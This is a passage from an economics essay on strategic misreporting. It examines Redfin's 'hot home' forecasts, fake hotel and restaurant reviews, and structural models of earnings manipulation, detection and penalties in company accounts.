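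More capable agents reduce the damage without removing it. If all agents are strategic and none is of the able type, a trusting user loses 562 percent of the potential gains, which leaves her far worse off than if she had done everything herself. She does as well as she would have alone when about 64 percent of the agents are able, and she still loses 36 percent of the potential gains when all of them are.

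## Field evidence: forecasts, reviews and company accounts

In the urn experiments, the researchers knew the colour of every ball. Outside the laboratory, they have to wait to learn the truth, and with company accounts they often never do. Forecasts with a short deadline are the easiest to check.

### Redfin's hot homes

Guo and Shmaya tested Redfin's "hot home" label, which promised at least a 70 percent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. They followed the homes that Redfin labelled in Cook County between 14 and 27 March 2018, and treated an offer as accepted once a listing's status changed to contingent, pending or sold. Of the 2,150 homes, 53.1 percent got an accepted offer within that time.

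Guo and Shmaya tested the hypothesis that the true chance was 70 percent or more, and report a p-value below 0.0001. The observed share was about 17 standard errors below 70 percent. This calculation treats the listings as independent, which is not quite true. But 28 independent listings with the same share of offers would be enough to reject 70 percent, so some clustering among neighbouring homes has little effect on the conclusion. A slump across the whole county in those two weeks would matter more, because it would reduce the chance of an offer on every listing at once.

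The shortfall fits the inflation that squared penalties predict, but a mediocre algorithm would produce the same number. Redfin's formula uses more than 500 attributes of each home. If its engineers had fitted it to a faster market or a better year, it could miss by 17 points without anyone intending to inflate the forecast.

Repeating the count in many places and years would help to separate honest error from deliberate inflation. Honest errors should be too high in some markets and too low in others, while deliberate ones should nearly always be too high, and smaller where buyers can easily check the label. Some cases would still be hard to classify, because a company has less reason to correct an honest error in its favour.

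### Fake reviews

Studies of fake reviews compare senders who face different costs of misreporting. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (*Promotional Reviews*, 2014) compared hotels' reviews on Expedia, where only customers who had booked could post, with the same hotels' reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could. Comparing each hotel with itself largely removes differences in quality. Reviews on TripAdvisor were more favourable, relative to Expedia, for small independent hotels than for branded chains with large owners.

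Hotels near an independent hotel also had worse reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia. Fake complaints posted by the independent hotel's owner would explain this, but a preference for independent hotels among TripAdvisor's users would not.

Luca and Zervas, in *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), studied restaurant reviews on Yelp. They couldn't see which reviews were fake, so they used the ones that Yelp's filter had set aside as suspicious, about 16 percent of the total. Chain restaurants were less likely to have suspicious reviews. The filter misses some fake reviews and flags some real ones, so the 16 percent is only an indirect measure of fraud.

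Guo and Shmaya cite both studies as evidence that firms differ in how much reputation they have at stake. That is reasonable, but chains also gain less from a good review because customers already know the brand, so their lower rate of cheating could reflect a higher λ, a smaller gain, or both. The comparison between websites is better evidence that misreporting responds to its cost, because posting a fake review is much harder on one site than on the other. It doesn't show how the cost grows with the size of a lie, since a review either comes from a real guest or doesn't.

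### The squared cost in company accounts

Accounting researchers usually assume that the penalty for overstating earnings rises with the square of the overstatement. Beyer, Guttman and Marinovic (2019), in *Earnings Management and Earnings Quality*, model a manager who knows her firm's true earnings, reports a figure to investors, and gains from a higher share price. Her penalty is λ (written c/2 in the paper) times the squared gap between the firm's reported and true equity (what it owns minus what it owes). Past overstatements stay in reported equity until she reverses them, so each new one adds a larger penalty than the last.

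Beyer and colleagues cite Barton and Simko (2002), who found that managers had less room to inflate earnings when the balance sheet already overstated the firm's net assets. This is some evidence that the cost of misreporting rises faster than the misstatement, though not necessarily with its square.

If the share price rises by β for each extra dollar reported, a manager in her last year overstates by β/(2λ), as in the models of a single reported number. Investors who know β and λ can subtract the overstatement.

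### Why inflation does not reveal its cost

Suppose three firms each report average earnings of 10, in millions of dollars.

| Firm | Price response (β) | Cost intensity (λ) | Overstatement | True average earnings | Reported average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Even a perfect measurement would show the same overstatement at A and B, although misreporting is twice as costly at B. The overstatement is 1 whenever β is twice λ.

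Researchers can estimate β from how share prices move when firms report, which distinguishes A from B. They still can't distinguish A from C, because the two have the same price response and the same reports and differ only in true earnings, which neither investors nor researchers see. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate λ for this reason. In their model, λ affects only the average report, and they can't tell whether a high average comes from inflated reporting or high earnings.

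The manager's motives are also unknown. If she gains w for each dollar added to the share price, she overstates by wβ/(2λ), and doubling both w and λ changes nothing observable. In *How uncertain is the market about managers' reporting objectives?*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues therefore fix the cost at half the squared distortion and estimate the manager's gain relative to it.

β isn't constant either. As *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) explains, investors who understand managers' incentives better react more strongly to reports, which gives managers more reason to inflate them. Reports can therefore become more inflated after a reform that makes incentives more transparent, even if λ hasn't changed.

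Beyer and colleagues can estimate the noise in firms' reports, meaning the distortions that vary from year to year in ways investors can't predict. These distortions tend to reverse because the penalty applies to the accumulated gap. Shocks to true earnings don't reverse in the same way, so the pattern of reversals in a firm's reports shows how much noise they contain. In 101,393 annual observations of American firms from 1990 to 2016, the variance of the noise averaged 45 percent of the variance of shocks to true earnings. When a firm reported an extra dollar, investors raised their estimate of that year's earnings by only about 60 cents.

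The noise also includes distortions from the accounting rules themselves, so the 45 percent doesn't measure dishonesty. The model leaves out managers who want to hit a particular target, and Beyer and colleagues warn that the estimates would be wrong if such omissions matter enough.

### What restatements add

The true figures sometimes become known when a firm corrects its past accounts. About 4 percent of companies listed on the two main American exchanges restate their earnings each year. In *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, a study of deliberate breaches of American accounting rules, Zakolyukina (2018) points out that this rate could mean that every company misstates its earnings and 4 percent are caught, or that 4 percent misstate them and all are caught.

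To choose between them, she models a chief executive who gains if he leaves while the share price is inflated, and estimates the detection probability and penalty that best reproduce the restatements in the data. For 2003 to 2010, she estimates that a manipulating executive faces a 2.95 percent chance of detection each year, or 13.91 percent over five years. If caught, he has a 15 percent chance of losing his job, which costs him 8.53 percent of his retirement wealth on average. His expected loss over five years is therefore less than 0.2 percent of that wealth. Because the expected loss is so small, 60 percent of chief executives in the model misstate earnings at least once.

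The components of this estimate have changed a lot between versions. Zakolyukina's 2012 dissertation, *Measuring intentional manipulation*, put the chance of detection at 9 percent and the loss at 1.5 percent of wealth. A 2014 revision put them at 6 percent and 24 percent, according to the abstract on Chicago Booth's *Faculty & Research* page. The versions use different models and samples, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. All three find a low expected cost and manipulation by a majority, at 63, 73 and 60 percent. These shared findings seem more reliable than any one estimate of the penalty.

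Later studies assume different reasons for misreporting. *Information versus Investment* (Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina, 2022) assumes that managers want to reach an earnings target and keep profits smooth. *Consequences of Misreporting* (Celentano, Choi and Coyle, 2026) assumes that firms inflate profits because investors then finance them more cheaply.

| | Assumed gain | Chance of detection per year | Over five years | Average penalty |
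|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zakolyukina | Leaving at an inflated share price | 2.95% | 14% | 8.5% of retirement wealth, if dismissed |
| Terry and colleagues | Reaching a target, smooth profits | 1.3% | 6% | Equivalent to 1.3% of mean profits |
| Celentano and colleagues | Cheaper finance | 2.1% | 10% | Fine of 1.2% of assets |

The five-year figures for the last two rows are compounded from the annual ones. All three are well below the estimate by Dyck et al. that a third of corporate fraud comes to light (95 percent interval 24 to 45 percent). They compared former clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed in 2002, with other firms. Their estimate doesn't depend on a model of why managers cheat, and they regard it as an upper bound. It also concerns fraud, while the models include milder misstatements that may be easier to hide.

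Estimates of misreporting also depend on assumptions about honest earnings. Bertomeu and colleagues studied 27,806 annual reports, 3,067 of which firms later restated. Their basic model has two equations for four unknowns, so they use the restatements to supply the rest. When they assume that true earnings follow a normal distribution, they find that reports overstate earnings by about a quarter of a percent of assets on average, and that overstating by 1 percent of assets carries an 8.5 percent chance of detection. When they let the data determine the distribution, the average overstatement is close to zero and the chance of detection is 21.3 percent. Assuming a normal distribution leads the first model to treat unusual earnings as manipulation. An earlier paper by the same team, *Is Earnings Management Really Rampant?* (2020), also finds that manipulation is modest. These findings are hard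 to reconcile with those of Celentano and colleagues, whose estimates imply that about 38 percent of firms not already under scrutiny are misreporting in a given year.

### Do managers respond to the cost?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 should provide a test of how penalties affect misreporting. It required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their firms' accounts, and auditors to examine the firms' internal controls. Terry and colleagues compared restatements before and after the act and found that detected misstatements became slightly more frequent and somewhat larger. These small increases don't necessarily mean the law failed, because the number of detected misstatements depends on both how many firms misreport and how many of them get caught. A higher fixed penalty also discourages small misstatements while leaving large ones worthwhile. They attribute the changes to slightly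 heavier consequences and a slightly lower chance of detection, which fell from 1.6 to 1.3 percent a year.

In the simulations, a high enough penalty stops all misreporting. Managers then cut spending on research and other long-term investment to reach their targets, and firms lose 5.7 percent of their value on average. No regulator has imposed such a penalty, so this response has only been simulated. The comparison of hotel reviews is more direct evidence that people misreport less when it costs them more.

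### The shape of the cost

In Terry and colleagues' model, a manager caught misreporting incurs a fixed cost plus a cost that rises with the square of the misstatement. At the average misstatement, the fixed part is 0.012 and the squared part about 0.0009, so the fixed part makes up 93 percent of the penalty. The two parts would be equal at a misstatement nearly four times the average.

A fixed cost and a squared cost affect detected misstatements differently. If managers who are caught bear a fixed cost even for a small lie, they misstate only when the benefit is large, so the average detected misstatement is large. A higher squared cost mainly reduces the spread. But the model fits the size and spread of detected misstatements worst. Actual misstatements include more extreme cases than the model can produce while also matching the average.

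*Fraud Power Laws* concerns those extreme cases. In a power law, the frequency of amounts above a threshold falls by a constant factor each time the threshold doubles, so very large restatements are far more common than under a normal distribution. If costs rise with the square of the misstatement, one ten times the usual size requires ten times the usual marginal gain, or a manager with a tenth of the usual λ. Either is possible, but the penalty may also stop growing once the fraud is large enough to ruin the manager.

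Researchers also disagree about where the quadratic cost comes from. Bertomeu and colleagues assume that the chance of detection rises with the size of the misstatement, then choose the penalty that makes the expected cost quadratic. For small misstatements, the chance and the penalty are each roughly proportional to that size. Terry and colleagues keep the chance constant and make the penalty quadratic. They tested whether larger misstatements were more likely to be detected and found no significant effect in either direction, though the sample was small.

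The choice of units also matters. Celentano and colleagues' average fine is about $53 million for a firm with $4.4 billion in assets, which corresponds to an overstatement of 5.7 percent of assets, or about $253 million. Because the fine depends on the square of the dollar amount, a firm with $690 million in assets, the median in their sample, would pay only about $1.3 million for the same percentage overstatement. That is 0.2 percent of its assets, compared with 1.2 percent for the larger firm. This difference follows from squaring dollars, and the study contains no evidence that regulators fine small firms at such a low rate.

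A sharper test would need price responses that differ for reasons unrelated to true earnings. Suppose an overstatement of d has either a squared cost of d² or a cubed cost of (2/3)d³. Both lead to an overstatement of 1 when β is 2, but when β is 8 the squared cost leads to an overstatement of 4 and the cubed cost to 2. Bertomeu and colleagues find that prices respond up to ten times more steeply when earnings are close to analysts' forecasts than when they are far from them. The test needs this kind of variation, but their estimates assume a squared cost.
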